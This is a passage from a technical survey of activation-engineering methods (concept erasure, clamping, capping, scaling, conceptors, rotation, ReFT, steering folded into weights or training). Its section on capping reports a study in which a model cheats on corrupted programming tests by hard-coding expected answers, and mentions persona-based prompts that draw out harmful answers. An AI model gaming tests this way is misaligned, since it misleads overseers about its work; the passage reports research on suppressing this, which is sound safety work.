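Removing the r-component is the simplest kind of concept erasure. The usual aim is that no linear classifier can predict from the activation whether the text has the property. This condition is called linear guardedness. Two early methods, INLP and RLACE, use training to find the directions to remove. INLP trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects out the direction it uses, and repeats. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE as a game between a linear predictor trained to recover the concept and a transformation of limited rank trained to prevent this.

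Belrose and colleagues replaced the training with a formula in *LEACE* (2023). In the notation of *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), with E for the activation, μ for the mean activation and Σ for the covariance matrix, it is

$$E' = E - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2}(E - \mu).$$

Read from the right, the formula first subtracts the mean and rescales the result so that it varies equally in all directions. P then keeps only the part that carries information about the concept. Σ^{1/2} converts that part back to the original units, and the formula subtracts it from E. For a concept with two values, such as positive and negative, P keeps at most one direction.

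If Σ has an inverse, the formula for such a concept simplifies to

$$E' = E - \frac{w\cdot(E-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where δ is the difference between the mean activations of the two groups. So LEACE measures the concept with one vector, w, and subtracts along another, δ. Take again the property that raises two uncorrelated numbers by 1 each, where the second number has a hundred times the variance of the first. Then δ is (1, 1) and w is proportional to (1, 0.01), like the weights of the ideal probe. LEACE subtracts (1, 1) from an activation whose first number is 1.01 above average. For the second number to cause the same subtraction, it would have to be 101 above average.

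*MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE reduces to plain removal when the activations average to zero and vary equally in all directions. Real activations may not meet either condition, as the large offset in GPT-2-XL showed. If the two film reviews were the whole dataset, LEACE would turn both into their mean, (1, 1), whereas plain removal would turn both into (0, 1).

The guarantee has limits even for linear scores. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a score can have the same mean in both groups and still tend to rank one group higher. For example, if the score is 0 for every negative text and 1, 1 and −2 for three positive texts, both means are 0, but a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one two times in three.

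*MidSteer* also uses the framework to switch a concept by reversing the sign of the concept's covariance with the activations. In the toy model, this swaps the two reviews, so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 1) and (−1, 1) becomes (3, 1). This is steering in any ordinary sense of the word, but adding a constant vector cannot do this.

### Where a constant vector is the best choice

The software applying LEACE doesn't know which texts are positive. If it did, a simpler edit would be enough. Belrose and colleagues call this version Oracle LEACE:

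$$X' = X - \Sigma_{XZ}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}(Z - \mathbb{E}[Z]).$$

X is the activation, Z is the label, 𝔼[Z] is the label's average, Σ_XZ is the covariance between activation and label, and Σ_ZZ is the variance of the label. With two equally common groups, the formula subtracts δ/2 from the activation of every positive text and adds δ/2 to that of every negative one. For the two reviews, the shifts are (−2, 0) and (2, 0). So when the labels are known, the smallest edit that removes the covariance adds one fixed steering vector to the positive texts' activations and another to the negative texts'.

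*Representation Surgery* (2024) reaches a similar result for steering in one direction only. The goal is to change the activations of negative texts, leave those of positive texts alone, and remove any linear trace of the difference. Among all affine changes (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that do this, adding the difference between the two means disturbs the activations least, in mean square. This is a good argument for the additive recipe, although the smallest change to the activations doesn't necessarily produce the best text.

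A third derivation specifies when the constant vector is right. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes steering as moving an activation x in the direction that most raises log p₊(x) − log p₋(x), where p₊ and p₋ are the densities of activations for positive and negative texts. If both are bell-shaped clouds with the same unit spread in every direction,

$$\nabla\big(\log p_+ - \log p_-\big) = -(x-\mu_+) + (x-\mu_-) = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

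The activation cancels, and what remains is the vector of Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA).

When the spreads are unequal, the activation x doesn't cancel out of the formula, so the push depends on x. In one dimension, suppose the activations of positive texts have mean 2 and variance 1, and those of negative texts have mean 0 and variance 4. The formula then gives a push of +2 at x = 0, but a slight push back at x = 3, of −1 + 0.75 = −0.25. A constant vector would push the second activation further above the positive mean. A constant vector works best when the two kinds of text differ only in where their activations are centred.

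### Clamping a feature

When Templeton and colleagues clamp a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the effect is mostly the same as adding a constant vector. Let f_i(x) be how active feature i is in the activation x, and W_i the feature's direction. Fixing the feature at the value c and leaving everything else alone shifts the activation by (c − f_i(x)) W_i. Few features are active at any token, so for nearly every feature, f_i is exactly zero at most tokens, and the shift there is the constant vector c W_i. For example, clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature while the model processes a text about cooking is the same as adding a constant vector, except where the text already mentions the bridge.

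Clamping can also consist of two steps, one of which is an addition. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) measures how much a model's decisions depend on a concept. The method first moves the activation to a neutral point with no component along the concept, then adds a multiple λ of a scaled vector, so the final component depends only on λ. Setting λ = 0 therefore replaces the original activation with the neutral point, whereas setting α = 0 in additive steering changes nothing.

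*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) compares addition and clamping mathematically for trained vectors. Both have the same conditions for stable and efficient training, but clamping is less sensitive to poorly chosen settings because it first subtracts the activation's existing component along the vector.

An experiment in *Thinking Leakage* (2026) favours the constant vector. *Thinking Leakage* studies models that can either reason in writing before they answer or answer directly, and measures how much reasoning remains in the direct mode. The researchers found a direction for this leftover reasoning and suppressed it in two ways, by shifting every activation by a constant and by clamping the component along that direction to a base level at every token. At the same dose, the shift left fewer traces of reasoning and produced fewer degenerate repetitions than the clamp. The researchers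 attribute the clamp's worse results to the loss of variation between tokens, which fits the toy example, where clamping made the two reviews identical. The shift also lowered accuracy more, as expected if it removed useful reasoning. But it raised the repetition rate above the untouched model's, so some of the lost accuracy probably comes from general damage rather than lost reasoning.

### Limits on a component's size

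Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). The axis is a direction that separates a chat model's default persona from other characters. When they told Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger, asked its name and steered it away from the default persona, it introduced itself as "Alex Carter". To hold a model near its default, they change an activation only if its component along the axis v falls below a threshold τ:

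$$h' = h - v\cdot\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\ 0).$$

The fourth row of the table above is this operation with τ = 0. Despite the name, the "cap" here is a lower limit. Replacing min with max makes it an upper limit.

Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the components in 912,000 recorded responses, which is also roughly the average for the default persona. Capping a single layer had too little effect to be useful, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64, and layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 prompts that use a persona to draw out harmful answers, the rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60%. Scores on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. The figures are probably a little optimistic, because they chose the layers and the threshold using these same results.

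A threshold also has to suit the activations it's applied to, a difficulty that a constant vector doesn't have. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared the model's default state in various languages with the thresholds that Lu and colleagues' method gives for English, and found that those thresholds don't transfer. If the default state in some language lies below the English threshold, capping will shift the model's activations even when its persona hasn't drifted.

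Meek and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of capping and addition. They studied reward hacking, here meaning that a model passes a programming test by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. They ran Qwen3.5-27B twice on each of 30 tasks with deliberately corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating. They used the original versions of the tasks to check whether the model could still program. All interventions acted at layer 35 on every token of the model's reasoning.

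They used three vectors. The first is a difference of means between passages where the model decides to cheat and passages where it declines to. They optimised the second separately for each operation. The third points towards passages that cite a written list of rules against cheating. The table gives the range over all the strengths or thresholds they report.

| Vector | Operation | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved the originals |
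|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Difference of means | Upper limit | 0–10% | 67–85% | 72–77% |
| Difference of means | Addition | 0–3% | 77–88% | 70–77% |
| Optimised | Upper limit | 0–3% | 75–83% | 63–70% |
| Optimised | Addition | 0% | 88–95% | 72–82% |
| Towards the rules | Lower limit | 10–22% | 50–62% | 73–82% |
| Towards the rules | Addition | 3% | 80–83% | 68–72% |

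With 60 runs per setting, most of the percentages for solved tasks are uncertain by about ten points either way, so the table doesn't show whether addition or capping works better with the difference-of-means vector. With the other two vectors, addition did better on the corrupted tasks. On the original tasks, the model solved more with addition than with capping when the optimised vector was used, but fewer with the vector towards the rules, and neither gap is clearly larger than the uncertainty. Addition also did better on 309 ordinary questions without code. With the strongest cap, the model still cheated in 18% of its answers and gave degenerate answers in 8%, compared with 12% and 6% for one of the additive settings.

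Meek and colleagues nevertheless recommend capping because it disturbs the model less, leaving most tokens alone and keeping the component within known bounds. It is reasonable to expect this to help on long tasks, where each unnecessary change is another chance for the model to go wrong, but in these experiments the smaller disturbance brought no clear gain in ability.

### Scaling

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, tested whether multiplying a few activations by numbers was enough to change a model's completion of "Rome is in" from "France" to "Italy". They learned the multipliers by gradient descent with three goals: swap the right and wrong answers, leave the probabilities of other tokens alone, and change as few activations as possible. On synthetic tasks, scaling did about as well as steering vectors on the first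 two goals and much better on the third. It also needs only one number per activation, instead of the thousands a steering vector needs.

Multiplication can strengthen, weaken or reverse a component the activation already has, but it can't introduce a new one. For example, (0, 1) has no sentiment component, and multiplying it by any number leaves that component at zero, whereas adding 2r makes it nonzero.

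Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, scale single numbers within an activation. They argue that a constant vector ignores how much activations vary between inputs and may distort useful directions. Their method, AUSteer, compares each number x_i in pairs of good and bad answers. If x_i is higher for the good answer in most pairs, AUSteer multiplies it by a factor above 1, otherwise by a smaller one:

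$$\hat x_i = x_i + \gamma_i x_i.$$

The size of γ_i grows with the share of pairs that agree, and the method changes at most 100 numbers in the whole model.

One example in favor of changing single numbers comes from an attention head of Llama 2 7B, tested on yes-or-no questions. The unsteered model got 70.5% right. Inference-Time Intervention, which adds a vector to the head's output, got 71.6%, and SADI, which adapts its change to the input, got 73.7%. Changing only the 84th of the head's 128 numbers gave 74.5%. However, that was the best result from trying one number in every four, and the best of 32 attempts will look good partly by luck.

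The scaling rule also goes wrong when x_i is negative. If x_i is typically −2 for good answers and −5 for bad ones, AUSteer gives it a positive γ_i because it is higher for the good answers. With γ_i = 0.5, scaling changes −2 to −3, which is closer to the typical value for bad answers. Adding a positive constant would have moved x_i in the right direction.

### Conceptors

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, replace the steering vector with a matrix. Their subtitle is "Improving Addition-Based Activation Engineering", so they clearly regard addition as one form of activation engineering among others. They collect n example activations as the rows of a matrix X and compute the conceptor

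$$C = R\,(R + a^{-2} I)^{-1}, \qquad R = \tfrac{1}{n} X^{\top} X.$$

To steer, Postmus and Abreu multiply the activation h by C and by a strength β, so h' = βCh. R records how large the examples' activations are along each direction. If λ is the mean square of their components along one of R's main directions, C multiplies h's component along that direction by λ/(λ + a⁻²). The "aperture" a sets how much of each component C keeps. C barely changes components along directions where the examples' activations are large, and it shrinks the others. They call this a soft projection because the factor can fall between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary projection multiplies each component by either 0 or 1.

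In the toy model, suppose λ is 9 along the sentiment direction and 1 along the other, with a = 1. The two factors are then 0.9 and 0.5, and β = 2 doubles them to 1.8 and 1. The favourable review becomes (5.4, 1) and the lukewarm one (−1.8, 1), so the conceptor amplifies the existing sentiment, whether positive or negative.

They tested the method in GPT-J with much the same set-up as Jorgensen and colleagues, steering with activations from prompts that contain worked examples ("hot:cold, old:"). The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs, and includes addition both with and without mean-centring.

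| Task | Addition | Addition, centred | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% |
| Capitalising a word | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Capitals of countries | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% |

The advantage is large on three of the five tasks, and conceptors also did better in the larger GPT-NeoX. But a conceptor for GPT-J contains nearly 17 million numbers (4,096 × 4,096), compared with 4,096 for a vector, and has one more setting to tune. Each figure is the best result across all layers and settings. The comparison shows that a more flexible operation can perform better on tasks with one-word answers. Postmus and Abreu did not measure side effects on the model's other abilities, and they leave more complex behaviour and larger models to later research.

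Conceptors also combine differently from vectors. A logical AND can join the conceptor for finding antonyms with the one for translating English into French, so that the model gives the French word for the opposite of an English one. The AND keeps a direction strongly only if both conceptors do. If one multiplies a direction by 0.8 and the other by 0.5, the AND multiplies it by 1/(1/0.8 + 1/0.5 − 1) ≈ 0.44. On three such combined tasks, this did better than averaging the two steering vectors.

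### Rotation

Adding a vector changes both the length and the angle of an activation. In the toy model, adding 2r reduces the favourable review's angle with r from 18° to 11°, and the lukewarm review's from 135° to 45°. Rotation methods control the angle directly and keep the length fixed.

*Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activation within a fixed plane that contains the steering direction, and leaves the components perpendicular to that plane unchanged. It presents rotation as generalising both addition and removal, since turning towards the direction strengthens the concept and turning to 90° from it removes the concept. Rotation can match the angle that addition or removal produces, but not the length, because it keeps the activation's original length. Removing the sentiment component turns (3, 1) into (0, 1), whereas rotating to 90° gives about (0, 3.2).

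With more dimensions, many activations have the required length and the required angle to the steering vector. COAST, the method proposed in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, chooses the one that minimises

$$(x-h)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(x-h).$$

Here h and x are the old and new activations scaled to length one, and Σ measures how strongly ordinary text activates each direction, so a change along a strongly activated direction is penalized more. According to *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), addition translates the activation, while COAST controls its angle and preserves its length.

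The cost formula appears to track actual losses in accuracy. Across six benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between average cost and accuracy was below −0.9. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* also reports a trade-off among the older methods, in which Addition steered the model effectively but lowered its accuracy on unrelated tasks, while Angular Steering preserved accuracy but steered much less. COAST did better than either method on steering and accuracy combined, according to the researchers who devised it.

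### Switches and feedback

Some methods add a fixed vector but decide from the activations whether to add it. Lee and colleagues' conditional steering uses

$$h' = h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v,$$

where proj_c h is the part of h along the condition vector c, sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and f is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. With c = r and a threshold of 0.8, the favourable review scores 0.95 and receives the vector, while the lukewarm one scores 0.71 and doesn't. (In this form the score depends only on how close h lies to the line through c, so (−3, 1) would also score 0.95.)

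As a function of h, this is not an addition of a constant. But once the condition is met, the software adds the same vector in every later forward pass, so the rest of the answer is ordinary additive steering. A person could get much the same result by reading each question and switching ActAdd on for those about medicine, and ActAdd would still be the same kind of method.

In other cases the strength varies. Meek and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Bharadwaj that shortens a model's reasoning by adding a fixed vector and adjusting its strength for each chunk of text. *VISPA* (2026), a system for steering models towards particular human values, offers three versions: one strength for all values, one strength per value, and a strength that a probe calculates for each input. A definition that requires a constant vector and strength would include the first two versions but exclude the third.

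PID Steering uses feedback only while Nguyen and colleagues construct the vectors. The version they build on ActAdd then adds the same finished vectors to the model's activations for every text, so it is additive steering in the strict sense. The control rule in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* falls outside that strict sense because it computes each vector from the current activation.

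Meek and colleagues put switched and scheduled vectors in order 0, the same class as ActAdd and CAA. Changes that scale with a component of the current activation, such as removing that component, belong to order 1. This division is sensible because in order 0 the activation at a given token may turn the push on or off but doesn't otherwise determine its size. Capping is hard to classify because it does nothing when the component is below an upper limit, like a switch that is off, but above that limit the push grows with the component.

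### Where to draw the line

The best mathematical argument for limiting the definition to adding constant vectors is that these additions follow simple rules. Adding two vectors at the same layer, in either order, is the same as adding their sum, and subtracting a vector exactly undoes its addition. Removal can't be undone, because both reviews end up at (0, 1) and can no longer be told apart. Rotation can be undone, but rotating and then adding gives a different result from adding and then rotating.

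Using this boundary to define activation engineering, though, would separate interventions that belong together. Half of Meek and colleagues' experiment would fall inside the field and half outside, even though both halves used the same model and layer and, for two of the three vectors, the same vector. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature would count as activation engineering at most tokens, but not where the text mentioned the bridge. And if the vector may vary, as it does in the Plug-and-Play Language Model, any change to the activations can be written as an addition, so the definition would exclude none of them.

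A compromise would be to require a fixed direction but let the strength vary with the activation, h' = h + s(h)v. This covers addition, removal, clamping, capping and switched vectors, so it is probably the most defensible version of the narrow definition. But it excludes conceptors and rotations, and, oddly, it would include LEACE only when the erased concept takes up a single direction. Erasing a concept with two values takes one direction, so LEACE would count there, but erasing a five-star rating may take four.

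The broad definition makes these decisions unnecessary, and it fits how the researchers describe their own work. Lee and colleagues place the techniques that improve on ActAdd under "the broader category of activation engineering". Ye and colleagues list scaling, conceptors, conditional steering and rotations as "alternative intervention rules" within activation steering. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) treats rotations and the gating of single dimensions as successors to CAA.

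The drawback is that readers can no longer tell from the term "activation engineering" alone how the activation was changed. They don't know whether the change is reversible, needs a threshold calibrated on similar texts, or can introduce a concept that the text lacks. Researchers also have to name the operation, as Postmus and Abreu do when they write "addition-based".

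## Does it still count if the change is trained or stored in the weights?

The narrow definition of activation engineering requires a "frozen" model, and the broad one requires an "inference-time" change. These terms conflate three questions: whether the change was found by optimisation, whether it alters the model's weights, and whether it happens only while the model is in use. ActAdd uses no optimisation, leaves the weights unchanged, and acts only while the model is in use. But a vector trained by gradient descent can also leave the weights unchanged, and one computed without optimisation can end up stored in them.

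"Frozen" is also ambiguous. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged during training and learns a correction BA, where B has only a few columns and A only a few rows. *Why Steering Works* therefore says that LoRA "freezes" W. But the finished model uses W + BA, so its weights have changed in the sense that matters here.

### Optimised and computed vectors

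Turner and colleagues distinguish methods that search for a steering vector by optimisation from methods that compute it directly, such as ActAdd. But they put both kinds in the activations column of their table of earlier work, so a method that uses optimisation can still count as activation engineering.

A trained vector still seems to count, because the software adds it in the same way as any other vector. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trains its vectors and still calls them steering vectors. *Why Steering Works* tested trained vectors and plain difference-of-means vectors at different strengths in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The log-odds of the desired answer over its opposite rose roughly in proportion to the strength and then levelled off. The log-odds of a coherent answer that fits the task peaked near zero strength and fell in both directions.

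Optimisation does require more computation and data. ActAdd needs one forward pass for each of two prompts, whereas an optimiser needs training examples and many passes with gradients. *From Weights to Activations* rates difference-based methods as efficient in both computation and data, and optimised ones as mixed on both. It also lists the absence of gradient computation as a practical advantage of steering in general, though this isn't true of the optimised methods it counts as steering.

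It also affects what a success means, since an optimised vector, like BiPO's, need not match anything in the model's own representations.

### A constant vector as a bias

Turner and colleagues write that their steering vectors act like "virtual bias terms". The earlier bias calculation for an MLP's output extends to the whole residual stream. Let m be the stream before the MLP, z the MLP's inner values, W its last matrix and b its bias. Then

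$$h = m + Wz + b,$$
$$h + \alpha v = m + Wz + (b + \alpha v).$$

Adding αv to the stream after a layer, at every position, is therefore the same as adding it once to that layer's bias. If the software instead adds αv to the outputs of the attention heads, the matrix W_O that follows turns the addition into αW_O v, which is also a constant. Some models have no such bias. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the usual MLP of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that has no bias term. Storing a steering vector in such a model would mean adding a bias to one layer, which takes 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B.

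ActAdd doesn't reduce to a bias, because it usually changes only the first few positions. But an ActAdd vector that enters a GPT-2 model before the first layer could still be stored in the weights, because GPT-2 models add a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings, and the ActAdd vector could be added to those. Later layers have no separate weights for each position.

Contrastive Activation Addition doesn't reduce to a bias either, since Panickssery and colleagues add the vector only at positions after the user's prompt. Inference-Time Intervention does reduce to one, because it adds the same vector at all positions. *ReFT* (2024), which introduced a way of training interventions, restates ActAdd in its own notation, with one difference vector added at every position. That version of ActAdd would be an ordinary bias, but it isn't the algorithm Turner's team published.

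### Removing a direction by editing matrices

Somebody can also store the removal of a direction in the weights. Let r be a direction of length one and P = I − rrᵀ the matrix that removes the r-component of whatever it multiplies. Suppose the software applies P to the token embeddings and again after every update to the stream. When the next update arrives, the stream h has no r-component left, so Ph = h and

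$$P(h + Wz + b) = Ph + PWz + Pb$$
$$\phantom{P(h + Wz + b)} = h + (PW)z + Pb.$$

Replacing W with PW and b with Pb therefore has the same effect as removing the direction at run time. In the toy model of film reviews, where r is (1, 0), PW is W with its first row set to zero. The replacement must cover every matrix that writes to the stream. In a model with 32 layers, these are the token embedding table and two matrices per layer.

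Removing the direction at only one layer has no simple counterpart in the weights, unlike addition at one layer, which corresponds to a change in one bias. The term Ph would no longer equal h, because the layers below have already written some of r into the stream, and this part of the stream passes on without being multiplied by any matrix. *ReFT* calls the residual stream "weightless" for this reason.

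Clamping at every layer can also be stored in the weights. The engineer edits the matrices as for removal, then adds 5r to every token embedding. Later updates can't change the r-component, so it stays at 5 throughout. Activation capping, however, changes an activation only when its component passes a threshold. Adding a constant or multiplying by a matrix can't implement that condition, so the engineer would have to build a new non-linear step into the model.

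These equivalences make it hard to define activation engineering by its effects. Suppose two engineers have the same model and refusal vector. One adds the vector at all positions during every forward pass, while the other saves b + αv in a new file and runs the model from that. Apart from rounding, their users get the same probabilities for every token. Both definitions count only the first engineer's method as activation engineering, so they must classify procedures rather than the resulting functions.

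### Treating every method as a weight update

*Why Steering Works* draws the opposite lesson and describes steering as a special case of changing the weights. Its general formula for one linear step of the model is

$$h_{i+1} = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h_i + (b + m_2\,\Delta b),$$

where m₁ and m₂ set the strengths. Fine-tuning a single layer changes both W and b, LoRA sets ΔW = BA, and a steering vector changes only b. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, fine-tuning can adjust about 16.8 million numbers and LoRA with eight columns in B can adjust 65,536, while a steering vector has 4,096. The change that LoRA makes, BAh_i, also depends on the activation, whereas the change from the vector is the same for every text.

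The researchers found similar curves of preference and coherence for all three forms. This suggests that too strong a fine-tuning update can do the same kind of damage as too strong a steering vector. The similarity is weaker evidence that the methods belong in one class, because any smooth change to a model has a roughly proportional effect while it is small, as Cai and colleagues' approximation implies, and any sufficiently large change is likely to harm the text.

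The formula also relies on calling the updates "dynamic". For it to describe ActAdd, b would have to take one value at the second token, another at the third and its original value at the tenth. A weight stays the same while the activations vary, so a b that changed from token to token would not really be a weight.

Adila and colleagues ask a narrower question: how closely can a trained change to activations match ordinary fine-tuning? When fine-tuning changes an MLP slightly, the product rule gives the change in its output as

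$$\Delta(Wz) = (\Delta W)\,z + W\,\Delta z.$$

Shifting the activation before it enters the MLP can change z, so it can account for the second term but not the first. A shift after the MLP can account for both. They intervene later still, after the MLP's output has joined the residual stream, because the MLP supplied only 40–70% of the magnitude there in the model they measured, and fine-tuning also changes attention's contribution.

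At that location, a trained intervention with 0.04% as many parameters as the model came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, on average over tasks and models. But the match is approximate, and some changes are possible with only one of the two methods. Suppose a layer outputs x + F(x), where F(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning the layer's last matrix can rescale F(x) but not x, while a linear change after the layer can only rescale the two together.

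| Input x | Original x + F(x) | Wanted 2x + F(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |

Fine-tuning can't produce the −4, because F(−2) is zero however much one rescales it. The linear change can't produce both outputs either, because it would have to double the first and multiply the second by 1.5. Together, the two methods can produce both. In Adila and colleagues' experiments, training both at once beat either alone by up to 3.8%, but only when they forced the two to learn different directions. Without that constraint, both learned much the same thing. The gain suggests that steering isn't just fine-tuning written differently.

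### Representation finetuning

Representation finetuning (ReFT) involves as much training as ordinary fine-tuning methods do, but the training never touches the model's weights. Its main version, LoReFT, replaces an activation h with

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh).$$

The rows of R are a few perpendicular unit vectors. Rh gives the activation's components along them, Wh + b gives the target values for these components, and Rᵀ turns the difference into a vector that is added to the activation. Gradient descent trains R, W and b to make the correct answers in a training set more likely.

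With a single direction, R = r, the formula includes several familiar operations. If W equals R, the two middle terms cancel and LoReFT adds the constant vector br. If W is zero, LoReFT clamps the component to b, and if b is also zero, it removes the component. Training can also produce a W that makes the new component depend on anything else in the activation. This flexibility requires training more numbers. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* cites evidence that ReFT often works well with four or more directions. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, four directions require 32,772 trained numbers at each layer, about eight times as many as a steering vector.

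The software applies LoReFT only at a fixed number of positions at the beginning and end of the prompt, and does not apply it to the tokens the model generates. *ReFT* compared LoReFT with LoRA on eight commonsense benchmarks, four arithmetic benchmarks and an instruction-following test in which GPT-4 compared the answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

| | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained numbers, as a share of LLaMA 7B | 0.826% | 0.031% |
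| Commonsense, LLaMA 7B | 74.7% | 80.2% |
| Commonsense, LLaMA 13B | 80.5% | 83.3% |
| Commonsense, Llama 3 8B | 80.8% | 86.6% |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA 7B | 46.9% | 42.6% |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA 13B | 51.1% | 49.6% |
| Instruction following, Llama 2 7B (win rate) | 81.5% | 85.6% |

The LoRA figures come from other papers, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gap. A stronger variant of LoRA also came closer to LoReFT on commonsense tasks, scoring 85.2% with Llama 3 8B. On arithmetic, LoReFT scored lower than LoRA with both models. The researchers suggest that long written reasoning weakens the effect of an intervention applied only to the prompt. This is plausible, but they also note that the arithmetic tasks are harder.

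ReFT fits the broad definition of activation engineering, although it learns its interventions beforehand by gradient descent. *ReFT* defines an intervention as "a single inference-time modification" of the model's representations and presents the method as a generalisation of earlier work, including ActAdd. *From Weights to Activations* classifies the method as optimisation-based steering. So these researchers use "inference-time" to refer to when the activations change, regardless of when the change was learned.

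*ReFT* separates such methods from parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family that includes LoRA, for a different reason. Methods in the LoRA family alter the computation for every token, whereas ReFT can act on the first token at one layer and the last token at another. *ReFT* also argues that RED, which learns a scaling and a constant shift for every layer, is better classed as an adapter because it acts at all positions. Choosing positions is an advantage, but it is a poor criterion for separating the two groups. Inference-Time Intervention also acts at every position, as does ActAdd as *ReFT* describes it, so both would count as adapters too.

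### Training a vector into the weights

Other researchers start from a direction in the activations and then change the weights to match. Zou and colleagues' LoRRA does this with an adapter. With h(x) for the original model's activation on a text x and h̃(x) for the adapted model's, training of this kind lowers a loss such as

$$\big\lVert \tilde h(x) - \big(h(x) + \alpha v\big)\big\rVert^2.$$

If v were the same for every text and position, training would be unnecessary, since a bias would bring this loss to zero. Training is worthwhile when the target varies with the text or when the adapter must also meet another goal.

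*ReFT* classifies LoRRA as parameter-efficient fine-tuning because it tunes weights, but expresses three other operations from the LoRRA paper as interventions on activations. One adds or subtracts a fixed vector, one adds the vector with a sign that depends on the activation, and one removes the activation's component along the vector.

Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, did the same kind of thing with honesty in the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. He first found vectors related to honesty and showed that adding positive or negative multiples of them made the model more or less honest. Then he fine-tuned the model with a loss that had two parts. One part was the usual loss on the text. The other depended on the cosine similarity between the activations and the honesty vector, which is

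$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

This measures only the angle between the two vectors, so (3, 1) and (6, 2) score the same against any v. The tuned model isn't a copy of the steered model, because it can reach the right angle in a different way, which may vary from text to text.

Ackerman reports that the tuned models showed a stronger effect than steering at run time and generalised better than models fine-tuned on the text alone. The second result is more informative because it suggests that the vector contributed something the training text did not. The first is harder to interpret because a larger multiplier would usually strengthen the steering too, while making the text somewhat worse. Ackerman also describes activation engineering as a means of "online control" and his own method as an extension of steering that makes such control unnecessary. By that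 usage, representation tuning grew out of activation engineering but isn't an example of it.

### Steering during training

A researcher can also add a vector while training a model and remove it afterwards. Suppose that some training data reward flattery, that matching the data requires a flattery component of 5, and that the model starts at 2. Ordinary training would change the weights until they produce 5. But if the researcher adds 3 along the flattery direction throughout training, the activations already match the data, so training changes the weights very little. Once she removes the vector, the model is back at about 2. As in steering, she adds a vector to activations, but here the vector pushes towards the trait she wants to keep out of the model. Because she stops adding it before anyone uses the model, a definition limited to "inference-time" changes excludes this method.

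*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* uses a steered model as the teacher for another copy of the same model. The researchers wanted to improve mathematical reasoning without giving the model any solutions to read.

1. The original model attempts 512 problems four times each.
2. The researchers separate the attempts that reach a correct answer within a set number of tokens from all the rest, which include correct but longer ones.
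3. They scale each activation to length one, average within each group and subtract. This gives a direction d, which they also scale to length one.
4. They test different layers and strengths α by letting the steered model continue attempts from the second group.
5. A frozen copy of the model becomes the teacher. Whenever it predicts a token, the software replaces its activation h with h + α‖h‖d.
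6. A second copy, the student, writes its own answers to new problems. At every token, training adjusts the student's weights so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

Afterwards the student works without any vector. For one DeepSeek model, steering the teacher raised the share of correct continuations in step 4 from 26.6% to 66.0%. The next table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. The four other training methods in it include reinforcement learning and a teacher that sees reference solutions.

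| | Before training | Best of four other methods | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 67.6% | 70.8% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.4% | 43.3% | 44.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 64.1% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3% | 66.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3% | 65.2% | 65.3% |

The gains over the untrained models are consistent, but the lead over the best competitor is mostly about a point or less, and negligible for Qwen3-4B. The comparison leaves out the steered teacher, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the student gained or lost by learning from the vector instead of using it.

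The teacher meets the broad definition even though all of this happens during training. Its weights stay fixed, and the software changes its activations during inference to control the probabilities it outputs. The student is then fine-tuned using these probabilities. Activation engineering is therefore one step of the method, but calling the finished student a steered model would be misleading.

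### The case for one family

*From Weights to Activations* makes the most explicit argument for treating weight changes and steering together. It defines adaptation as "any systematic method that reliably modifies model behavior to meet new requirements". On this account, fine-tuning changes the weights, which determine which behaviours are possible, and steering changes the activations, which determine which of those behaviours occurs. The paper argues that the mechanism is secondary because both methods lead to a new behaviour.

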